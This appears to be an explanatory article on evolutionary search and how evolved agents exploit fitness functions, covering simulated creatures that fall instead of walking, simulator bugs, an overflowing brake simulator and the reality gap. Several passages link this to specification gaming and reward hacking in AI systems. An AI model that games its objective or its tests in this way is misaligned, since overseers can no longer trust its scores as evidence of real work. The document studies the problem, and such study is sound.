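# Evolutionary search for agent behaviour and the exploitation of fitness functions

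## How evolutionary search works and what a fitness function measures

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding designs. A program generates many candidates, tests each one, makes slightly altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds of generations. The candidates can be lenses, schedules or software. When they are agents (robots, simulated animals or programs that take in information and act on it), their behaviour evolves.

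Evolutionary search suits problems where people can recognise a good result without knowing how to build one. Engineers normally train a neural network by calculating whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in it would reduce the error, which requires an error formula with the right mathematical properties. Evolutionary search needs only a way to rate the result, according to *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen.

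*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too difficult for a human to design but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them. Three main families of algorithm followed. Genetic algorithms, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, treat each candidate as a string of genes and rely heavily on mixing the strings of two parents. Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, treat each candidate as a list of real numbers and vary it by adding random noise. Genetic programming, which John Koza made widely known with a 1992 book of that name, evolves computer programs themselves. Researchers first experimented with evolving the behaviour of autonomous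 robots in the early 1990s.

### One turn of the loop

Underneath the differences, the same loop runs in nearly all of these methods:

1. The program fills a population with candidates, usually random ones.
2. It runs every candidate in the task and gives each a score. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with high scores.
4. It copies the parents with changes. Mutation alters an inherited value at random. Recombination, also called crossover, assembles a child from parts of two parents.
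5. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the program goes back to step 2 until a score is high enough or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the candidates are four controllers for a legged robot, and each consists of three numbers between 0 and 1 that set the robot's stride length, stepping rate, and forward lean. The fitness function is the distance the robot covers in a minute. The figures below are invented.

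| Controller | Stride, rate, lean | Distance | Chance of being picked, in proportion to score | Chance of being picked, as the better of a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 1 m | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 | 4 m | 40% | 50% |
| C | 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 | 3 m | 30% | 33% |
| D | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 2 m | 20% | 17% |

The simplest selection rule keeps the top half and discards the rest, so B and C survive. Recombination gives child E B's stride and lean and C's rate (0.7, 0.8, 0.5), and child F C's stride and lean and B's rate (0.6, 0.4, 0.3). Mutation then raises E's lean to 0.6 and lowers F's stride to 0.2. In the next round of tests, E covers 5.5 metres and F covers 0.5. The average for the new population of B, C, E and F is 3.25 metres, up from 2.5. E and B become the next parents, and C, which was a parent one generation earlier, is discarded.

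This procedure contains no information about how to walk or what walking is. Mutation made one child better and probably ruined the other, and the improvement came from testing both and discarding the failure. E would have received the same score if it had covered its 5.5 metres by sliding on its belly.

The last two columns of the table show other common ways of choosing parents. They differ in selection pressure, which is how strongly a difference in score changes the number of offspring. If B had walked 40 metres instead of 4, the proportional rule would pick it 87% of the time, but the random-pair rule would still pick it half the time, because that rule depends only on which candidate in a pair scored higher. Strong pressure, such as keeping only the top fraction, often makes a population converge quickly, but it can also remove variety, including unusual candidates that might have led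 to a better design.

Real experiments run the same loop at a larger scale. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), the best 15 of 150 agents became the parents of each new generation. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), 150 neural networks evolved over 1,100 generations, or about 165,000 evaluations in a single run, each of which is a chance for any quirk in the score to show up.

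### Genotype, phenotype and the evolved controller

The three numbers in the table are a genotype, the inherited description that the program copies and mutates. The robot's gait is the phenotype, the body or behaviour that the genotype produces in an environment. The program selects genotypes according to the phenotypes they produce.

In most work on evolved agents, the genotype describes a neural network, a web of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Sensors feed the first layer of units, and the last layer drives the motors. In a typical small network, from *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, eight proximity sensors and nine camera units feed nine intermediate units, which feed two outputs that set the speeds of the robot's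 two wheels. The genotype is a list of 182 weights. No single weight stands for "approach food" or "avoid walls", and changing one may alter the robot's behaviour in every situation or have no visible effect.

In symbols, a simple network without memory or randomness is a function

$$y = F(x, W)$$

where *x* is what the sensors report, *W* is the list of weights and *y* is the command to the motors. Evolution changes *W*. The values of *x* come from whatever the agent happens to meet during its trial. So the score depends on *W* only through the behaviour that *W* produces on those particular inputs, and two very different lists of weights will get the same score if they behave alike in the test.

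Some agents also learn during their lives, so their behaviour depends on learning as well as inheritance. The agents in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* adjusted their own weights over 1,000 practice episodes before they were evaluated. Their offspring inherited the parents' starting weights, not the adjusted ones. Selection of this kind favours genotypes that are good starting points for learning, and an untrained copy of the best agent may perform badly.

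### Explicit and implicit selection

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the fitness function to horse breeders, who mate the fastest animals to pass on the trait they prefer. The function automates this choice by measuring phenotypes and ranking them according to what the researcher hopes to evolve. This is called explicit selection because a person has written the selection rule.

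Selection in wild populations is implicit. A hare that outruns foxes tends to leave more young than one that does not, but no fitness function scores either of them. Researchers imitate this in software with programs that copy themselves and compete for something scarce, such as processor time or memory. This work is a large part of the field called artificial life. Biologists also speak of a hare's fitness, but they mean its success in leaving offspring, which they can count only afterwards. In explicit selection, the score is calculated first and determines which candidates reproduce.

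An exploit is a behaviour that earns a high score without serving the intended goal, so it requires someone to have a goal. A cuckoo that leaves its eggs in another bird's nest is not cheating natural selection, because natural selection has no goal. A researcher who runs a population of self-copying programs to find something out does have a goal, even though no one has written a score.

Implicit selection also continues under explicit selection. A breeder who selects only for speed still gets foals only from mares that can carry them, so fertility is selected for too. The survey of the field in *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) finds that much research on evolved neural networks nevertheless scores agents against fairly explicit objectives: fixed benchmarks, structured contests or duels with clear criteria for winning.

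### Goal, score and disposition

When people say that a population evolved "to walk", as they often do, they may mean that the designer wanted walking, that the fitness function rewarded it, or that the surviving agents walk. These three things can differ, and most problems with evolved agents start from such differences.

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to do. It may be vague, and the designer may leave parts of it unwritten because they seem obvious. The fitness function is code that assigns each trial a number. It usually measures a proxy for the goal, such as distance covered. The evolved agent's disposition is what it would do in all the situations it might meet, including those never tested.

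Writers on machine learning make much the same distinctions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at Google DeepMind call these the ideal, design and revealed specifications. "Disposition" is slightly broader than the revealed specification, or what the system actually does, because it includes behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

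A fitness score can be misleading because of luck. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a later chapter of the same textbook, describes a simulated two-legged walker that must average more than 300 points over 100 randomly generated terrains. When fitness was the score from a single run, some weak walkers reproduced because their terrain happened to be easy, and the best agent averaged only about 220 to 230 points in the final test. When fitness was the average of 16 runs, the final agent passed 300. Averaging required sixteen times as much computing per candidate, and it worked because the single-run score was a noisy measure of the intended goal. More runs would not correct a fitness function that measures the wrong thing.

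An experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, which Lehman and colleagues recount, shows all three levels at once. The researchers were studying how networks learn new things without losing old ones, and they wanted agents that could learn during their lives which objects were safe to eat. Each agent met a series of objects several times and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers reshuffled which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that no lineage could inherit the knowledge of which were safe. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including the information that identified the objects.

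The objects always alternated between food and poison, and the networks had evolved to reverse their most recent response, eating one item and refusing the next. The goal was for the networks to learn to tell the objects apart, but the fitness function rewarded correct choices in the sequence presented. On that sequence, a network that alternates matches a perfect learner and may well beat one, since a real learner has to taste a poison before it can know to avoid it. If the order is shuffled, with food and poison equally common, the alternating network is right only about half the time. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order.

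Both dispositions got the same score because the test contained no situation in which they led to different actions. Which one takes over then depends on how easily mutation can produce each, and a flip-flop needs far less wiring than a memory for objects. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired outcome. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a similar account of trained AI models, called the behavioural selection model. In it, patterns of thought spread to the extent that they cause behaviour that gets them selected, and some patterns are more likely than others from the start.

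Behaviour that the fitness function does not specify is not always an exploit. Floreano and Keller describe round, two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive through a looping maze without hitting the walls. The robots had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. Their wheels turned equally well both ways, and the fitness function did not specify a direction of travel. In all three populations, the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that set off the other way tended to run into corners. Every fitness function leaves many aspects of behaviour unspecified, and selection and chance determine them, sometimes in ways that suit the designer.

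### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997, in a paper on university audits that FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* cites: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results become a worse measure of what pupils know once a school teaches only for the exam.

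The invented robots show how this can happen without anybody intending to cheat. Among random controllers, distance may be a fair guide to walking, because most of those that get anywhere do so by taking some kind of step. Suppose one controller in a thousand flings itself forward and slides. It hardly affects the relation between distance and walking in a random sample. But if it slides ten metres while the best walker covers six, it will be a parent of the next generation, and some of its children will slide further. After enough generations, selecting for distance produces a population in which nearly every controller slides, and a long distance no longer indicates a good walk.

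The same failure has other names outside evolutionary computing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the marks without the learning. Researchers usually call it reward hacking in work on language models and in reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives.

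Lehman and colleagues think that digital evolution most commonly surprises researchers, probably, through a gap between what they meant to select and what they did select. They asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and published 32, drawn from 90 submissions and representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The collection is good evidence that the problem occurs across many laboratories and kinds of task. It can't show how often the problem occurs, because an experiment in which the fitness function selected what researchers intended would have produced no story to send in.

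## Simulated creatures bred to walk, jump and swim

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims published two papers about virtual animals in a physics simulation. Their bodies were rigid blocks connected by joints, and small networks inside the blocks moved the joints. Earlier researchers had evolved controllers for stick figures whose shape a person had fixed. Sims evolved the body and the controller together, so nobody had to decide how many legs, if any, a walking creature should have. The creatures remain among the field's best-known products, and Sims later contributed the story of their early failures to the collection by Lehman and colleagues.

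### From a graph to a body

Each creature's genotype is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node describes one block: its dimensions, the type of joint that attaches it, and how far the joint can bend. Each arrow attaches another block and sets its position, angle and scale. To build the body, the program starts at one node and follows the arrows. If an arrow leads from a node back to itself, the block repeats, up to a limit stored in the node, so a single leg-segment node can produce a chain of segments. Two arrows from the body to the same leg node produce two legs, one of which can mirror the other. A mutation that increases the length stored in the leg node therefore lengthens every leg built from it.

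Each node also contains a piece of the controller, which the program copies whenever it copies the block. Sensors can detect the angle of a joint, contact with the ground or with another block, and the direction of a light. The 23 kinds of unit that process these signals are more varied than the weighted sums of an ordinary neural network. They include comparisons, memories, and oscillators that produce a steady rhythm without input. The outputs of these units act as muscle forces on the joints.

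A typical population held 300 creatures. In each generation, the highest-scoring fifth survived and the program replaced the rest with the survivors' offspring. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

For swimming, Sims turned gravity off, added water resistance, and scored the distance a creature's centre of mass travelled per unit of time. He measured distance from the starting point so that swimming in circles would score poorly, and gave more weight to speed near the end of the trial so that one hard push at the start would not be enough. For walking, a term he used loosely for any way of moving on land, he turned on gravity and friction and scored horizontal speed.

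Separate runs with the same fitness measure produced creatures that moved in different ways. Some swimmers paddled with flippers or wagged a tail, and others resembled long water snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some waved a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Sims also bred creatures to follow a light, scoring them by their average speed towards it over several positions of the light. Some followed it reliably. Others turned towards it from only certain directions but could still achieve a respectable average.

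The other 1994 paper replaced the fixed score with a contest. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their final distances from the cube, one creature's score is

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the opponent's is the same with the distances swapped. A creature that finishes 1 metre from the cube while its opponent finishes 3 metres away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. Keeping the opponent away therefore pays as well as getting there quickly, and the creatures that evolved did both. One nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller opponent down. The overall winner whisked the cube away with one arm and caught it with the other. A crab-like creature walked competently past the cube and over its opponent. Most behaved the same way whatever the opponent did.

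### Falling instead of walking

When Sims first tried to evolve creatures that moved on land, the fitness function was their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

An invented example shows why this pays. A uniform pole 10 metres tall has its centre of mass 5 metres up. If it topples and its foot stays in place, the centre of mass ends up about 5 metres to one side. Spread over the trial, that is

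$$\frac{5\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{s}} = 0.5\ \text{m/s}$$

without a single step. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A creature one metre long would have to cover five times its own length to match the 10-metre pole, which takes a rhythm, joints that work in the right order, and some grip on the ground. To improve the pole, mutation only has to increase one number. Sims's program also made larger changes to larger numbers, so tall bodies could grow taller in bigger jumps.

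The pole is an exploit because it can fall only once, not because it looks odd. Sims accepted creatures that moved by waving a limb in the air, but they could keep going. In a 100-second trial, the pole would average only 0.05 metres per second, while a steady walker's score would stay the same. But longer trials need more computation. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* reports Sims's remark that the physics took more than 95% of the system's computing time. Trials ten times as long would therefore have made a run nearly ten times slower.

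To stop tall creatures from scoring by falling over, Karl Sims had the program run the simulation before each trial with no friction and no muscle forces. It began measuring movement only once the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. A creature shaped like a pole was therefore already lying flat when the trial began, and its fall earned nothing. The fix also affected which other creatures could win, because one with limp joints would start in a heap and have to get up before it could walk.

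Sims used the same settling phase in the contests over the cube, and added a sloping barrier that forced taller creatures to start further back. Some contestants still reached the cube by falling forward with their arms out, but height alone no longer gave them the advantage it had given the first land creatures.

### Two scores for a jump

Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague built on Sims's work, using different simulation software, and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. Krčah first scored each creature by the greatest height that its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures jumped as intended, standing about 15 centimetres tall and rising about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally the winner was a tall tower that did not move at all but scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

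Krčah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored zero. In the next set of experiments, some creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and they were again extremely tall. Krčah watched them and saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. Because the foot was the block that had started lowest, its height counted as a jump.

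The table compares three bodies under both scores and a third possible score, how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. The jumper has roughly the dimensions that Lehman and colleagues report, with its centre of gravity assumed to be halfway up. The tower and the pole are invented examples.

| Body | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Rise of centre of gravity |
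|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, leaps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower, 1 m tall | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Top-heavy pole, 1 m tall, turns over | 80 cm | 70 cm | 0 cm |

A tower only 30 centimetres tall beats the jumper under the centre-of-gravity score. Switching the score to the lowest block fixed the problem with the tower, but the pole scored ten times as much as the jumper. Scoring the rise of the centre of gravity would rank all three bodies correctly, but a creature that began the trial folded up could score highly by straightening into a tower with its foot still on the ground.

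Ordinary squat creatures can't raise their lowest block far without leaving the ground, so for them the block's height is a good proxy for jumping. Goodhart's law applies because selection can change the body's shape as well as its movements.

Researchers could not see the problem from the numbers alone, because a tenfold improvement looks like a great success until somebody watches the behaviour. The same problem can distort comparisons between methods. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, compared breeding algorithms by counting how many trials each needed before a creature reached a preset winning score, with jumping as one of four tasks. Under a measure like this, a somersaulting pole would count as an early win.

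### Faults in the simulated physics

Sims's jumpers exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to impossibly strong grasshoppers. These creatures did leave the simulated ground, so a better definition of jumping would not have excluded them.

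One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine building the creature. A real 10-metre pole would fall over and cover the same distance as the simulated one, so the measure was badly chosen. A real block creature would not move by knocking its corners together, so in that case the simulator was faulty. Fixing the first problem means changing the scoring rule, while fixing the second means changing the physics code. Faulty physics also matters to anyone who wants to build an evolved robot, because real machines behave differently from their simulations even when the software has no bugs.

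The swimmers exploited the way the simulator handled time. A simulator can't follow motion continuously, so it moves the world forward in short steps. Sims at first used the simplest procedure, Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For slow movements the error is small. For fast ones it can add energy that came from nowhere, as a part swinging back and forth on an ideal spring shows. In reality its energy *E* stays constant. Under Euler's method, every step of length Δ*t* changes it to

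$$E_{\text{new}} = E\,(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)$$

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that swings once per second gains about 0.4% per step. A part that swings ten times per second gains about 39%. Water resistance makes the real calculation more complicated, but Sims's creatures benefited from the same kind of error. They twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

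Sims patched both bugs, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics. The simulator he described in print used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error grows. It also cut a step short if two blocks would otherwise sink too far into each other. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors, and added that letting them do so was an amusing but perhaps impractical way to debug a simulator.

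### Soft robots that shrank

Nearly twenty years later, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) complained in *Unshackling Evolution* that evolved bodies had become no more complex or natural than Sims's. They suspected that rigid blocks were part of the reason, so they built robots from up to 1,000 small cubes of soft or hard material, some of which swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle. The genotype was a network that took a cube's coordinates and returned the material, if any, that belonged there. Such a network could easily create whole regions of muscle or bone, and the resulting robots far outperformed others whose genotype listed every cube separately. Fitness was the distance the centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Some of the winners galloped. The researchers challenged several scientists to design a faster robot by hand from the same materials, but none of them did.

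These soft robots also evolved to exploit a fault in the simulator. To save computing time, the software estimated how short its time steps needed to be from the number of cells in a robot. It treated large bodies as less stable and gave them short steps, while small bodies got long ones. Lehman and colleagues recount that robots evolved with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the software registered a collision. The software then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and this free energy made the robots vibrate rapidly across the floor.

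A cell moving down at 10 centimetres per second can sink 0.1 millimetres into the ground in a time step of one millisecond, and 1 millimetre in a step of ten. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return roughly a hundred times as much energy. The robots could not change the time step directly, but their genotypes determined their size, which in turn determined the time step.

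The researchers changed how the time step was calculated so that robots sank less far into the ground, and they increased the damping on contact. They also raised the minimum size of a robot, which excluded the bodies for which the physics was worst, along with any good small robots, but did not correct the physics itself.

Watching the winning robots helps less here than it did with Krčah's poles. Cheney and colleagues list a bouncing gait among the ordinary results of their published experiment. In this gait, a long body shakes its rear section up and down to move forward. A robot that vibrates because its muscles shake it may look much like one that vibrates because the floor keeps ejecting it, so telling them apart requires checking the forces.

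Patching a simulator can also expose another fault. William Punch and a group of physicists evolved arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. They hoped to find a new low-energy structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the search put every atom at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model, the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The same code served as both simulator and fitness function, so it is equally fair to call the fault bad physics or a bad measure.

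### An aircraft brake with a perfect score

The Swedish software researcher Robert Feldt ran into a numerical version of the problem in 1997 while trying to evolve a program to control an arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft with a cable. The cable runs to two drums, and the program sets how hard the drums brake. Lehman and colleagues place the system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's own papers describe a runway.

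*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) gives the requirements. The aircraft could weigh between 4 and 25 tonnes and arrive at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program had to stop it within 335 metres while keeping the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 g, and the load on the aircraft's structure within a set limit. The fitness function added up penalties for breaking these limits, so a perfect program scored zero.

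Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, though Feldt had expected the task to take many generations. They seemed to stop even heavy bombers gently. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the force became too large for the computer to store, and a number that grows too large can roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its last digit. The simulator then recorded no force on the aircraft or the pilot, so the fitness function gave this destructive braking a perfect score.

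The rule against large forces was correct, and a harsher penalty would not have helped, because the penalty on a force of zero is still zero. This kind of error has to be fixed in the force calculation. It was noticed because the creatures succeeded so quickly, but a subtler error that raised scores gradually might have been mistaken for progress.

Feldt's 1998 results look much more like those of a difficult problem. Feldt evolved 80 programs, each the best of a run with 1,000 candidates and 200 generations, and tested them on 10,000 simulated landings. On average they broke at least one limit in 13% of the landings. The best program failed 392 times and the worst 3,609 times. Feldt called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" because every program evolves against it, so a mistake in it can affect them all.

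*Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes how engineers could use evolution's tendency to find weak points. They could evolve many rough programs early in a project and use the programs' failures to question the requirements. In a larger set of 400 brake controllers, some programs stopped aircraft in time only by decelerating the pilot too hard, while others kept the deceleration within limits but didn't stop the aircraft in time. None exceeded the limit on the cable, and Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. The earlier overflow is a reason to check the force calculation before choosing a weaker cable.

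### Bodies since then

*Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024) divides earlier designs into rigid bodies with joints, such as Sims's, and soft bodies without them, such as Cheney's. It combines the two in robots with bones and joints under a soft exterior, and assumes little in advance about the shape of the skeleton or the flesh. This allows more designs that no engineer would have drawn, but makes it harder to foresee which bodies will exploit a scoring rule. A simulator for such robots must handle joints, soft tissue and ground contact together, so there are more places where an error could give a robot free energy.

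## Robots and circuits evolved on real hardware

Testing candidates in the physical world prevents them from exploiting simulator errors, such as the faulty time step that gave Sims's simulated swimmers energy. But every trial takes real time, and the researcher no longer controls everything in the test. Heat, radio waves and small differences between chips of the same model are part of the trial, whether or not anyone has thought about them.

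### A robot bred to drive without hitting the walls

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran one of the first experiments in which every candidate drove a real robot. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled disc 55 millimetres across with eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects. In each generation, a workstation connected by cable ran 80 neural-network controllers on the same robot, one after another, in a looping corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide. Each controller drove for 24 seconds. The workstation then turned the wheels at random for 5 seconds, so that if one controller jammed the robot in a corner, the next would not start there. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took about 65 hours.

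The fitness function was

$$\Phi = V\left(1-\sqrt{\Delta v}\right)(1-i)$$

where *V* is the average speed of the two wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds (counting direction), and *i* is the reading of whichever proximity sensor responds most strongly. All three run from 0 to 1. The robot could measure them itself, so nobody had to track its position.

Each factor rules out one way of scoring well without driving properly, as these invented figures show:

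| Behaviour | *V* | Δ*v* | *i* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still in open space | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spinning on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scraping along a wall at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving at 60% of full speed in a slight curve, with a wall nearby | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Because the formula multiplies its three terms, a robot standing still in open space scores zero. If the terms were added, it would collect two of the three possible points. The square root increases the penalty for small differences in wheel speed, so a Δ*v* of 0.04 lowers the robot's score by 20% instead of 4%.

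In the early generations most controllers spun on the spot, and the best ones crept forward at about 2 millimetres per second. By around generation 50 the best robots drove smoothly, hit nothing and could complete whole laps. Later generations improved only in speed, and they never exceeded 48 millimetres per second, although the motors could reach 80. The sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have travelled 24 millimetres between readings. The narrowest part of the corridor left it only 25 millimetres to spare.

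The best controllers also avoided unfamiliar objects, worked in full sunlight, and drove other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently. They did better than a standard hand-designed controller, which got stuck when obstacles on the left and right activated its sensors equally.

The formula doesn't measure whether the robot gets anywhere, though, so a robot that shuttled back and forth along a straight stretch could also have scored well. Presumably laps were easier to evolve in this corridor with such a small network.

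### Scoring the result or the method

Designers of fitness functions have to decide how much of the solution to write into the score. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, call a term "behavioural" if it measures how a robot acts, and "aggregate" if it measures what the robot has accomplished by any means. To breed robots that avoid obstacles, a behavioural term might reward turning when the front sensors respond, while an aggregate term might simply count collisions. The survey ranks seven kinds of fitness function by how much the designer must already know about the solution:

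| Kind of fitness function | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing known correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to be useful | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then harder ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of useful actions and results | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
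| Competitive | Doing better than other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The final result alone | Very low |

By these definitions the Khepera formula is behavioural, since it measures wheel speeds and sensor readings. An aggregate formula could instead count completed laps. But the best early robots moved at 2 millimetres per second and covered about 5 centimetres in a trial, so all of them would have scored zero and selection could not have favoured any robot over another. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem.

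Rewarding the method gets evolution started, but Nelson and colleagues argue that for complex tasks it mainly refines a strategy the designer already had in mind. Partial credit for results can also mislead. For example, if a robot has to find a lamp in a building full of walls, a score for getting closer can penalise the right route, which may lead away from the lamp at first. The survey suggests using a tailored function until the robots can do the task badly, then scoring only success while they compete against each other. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* recommends keeping several objectives separate instead of combining them into one number. Some of these objectives can be proxies that guide the early generations.

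Both kinds of score can be exploited. An aggregate score can be raised by any trick that produces the measured result, while a robot can earn a behavioural score by making the right movements without doing the task, like the imaginary one that shuttles back and forth. The survey notes that most failed attempts probably went unpublished, so it can't show which kind of score fails more often.

The environment can sometimes make a term in the fitness function unnecessary. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved Khepera controllers in an arena cluttered with cylinders and left out the fitness factor for distance from obstacles. The factor was redundant because a robot that keeps hitting obstacles can't also drive fast and straight.

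### The gap between simulation and reality

Jakobi and colleagues evolved their controllers in a simulator and then loaded them into a real robot. Each run of the obstacle task involved 1,000 evaluations of two 20-second trials, which would have taken more than 11 hours on a real robot but took about 40 minutes in simulation. This speed is the main advantage of simulation. Its main drawback is the "reality gap", which means that a controller that works in the simulator may work badly, or not at all, on the real robot.

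Real sensors give slightly different readings each time, and real wheels don't turn at exactly the commanded speed. A simulator that leaves out these variations is more predictable than the world, and selection favours controllers that exploit that predictability.

To test this, the three researchers measured a Khepera's sensors and motors in detail and built a simulator from the results. They then evolved controllers with no random noise, with about as much noise as they had measured, and with twice as much. They ran each condition five times on obstacle avoidance and five times on driving towards a lamp, and marked the controllers out of 10 for the quality of their behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real robot matched it. The average marks were:

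| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best results in every column. The marks were subjective and there were only five runs per condition, so the individual controllers are more informative than the averages. One controller that evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off the circuit and hit things because its controller was blind on one side.

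Too much noise in the simulator caused the opposite problem. One controller used a light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the wheel on the other side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light at both sensors was slightly too weak to trigger a response. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot, which had less noise, jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

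Adding noise therefore helps when it makes an unrealistic strategy fail during evolution, but a controller can also come to depend on the noise itself. Jakobi later proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the features a task requires and omit everything else or hide it with noise. Another remedy is to continue evolution on the physical robot. Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi found that controllers which transferred badly from their simulator became successful after a few more generations there.

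### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Faithful simulation isn't practical for some candidates. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose connections and logic functions a computer can rewrite. Engineers normally treat its cells as on-off switches and use a clock to keep them in step. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Thompson provided no clock and let the search use any physical behaviour of the silicon.

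The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, configured by a 1,800-bit genotype. Each cell passed on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible without a clock or external timing components.

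Every candidate heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, so a circuit that merely alternated its answers, as Ellefsen's food-and-poison networks did, would have gained nothing on average. In simplified form, the fitness function was

$$\text{fitness} = \left|\,k_1 \bar{V}_1 - k_{10} \bar{V}_{10}\,\right|$$

where the two *V̄* terms are the average output voltages during the 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz tones. The constants *k* differed by only 0.7%, but without that difference evolution got stuck. Slight effects in the voltage measurement gave a positive score to circuits that simply connected the input to the output, and the population could not get past them. Thompson adjusted the constants until such circuits scored zero. An earlier measure, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. It gave no credit for the very small improvements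 that evolution needed.

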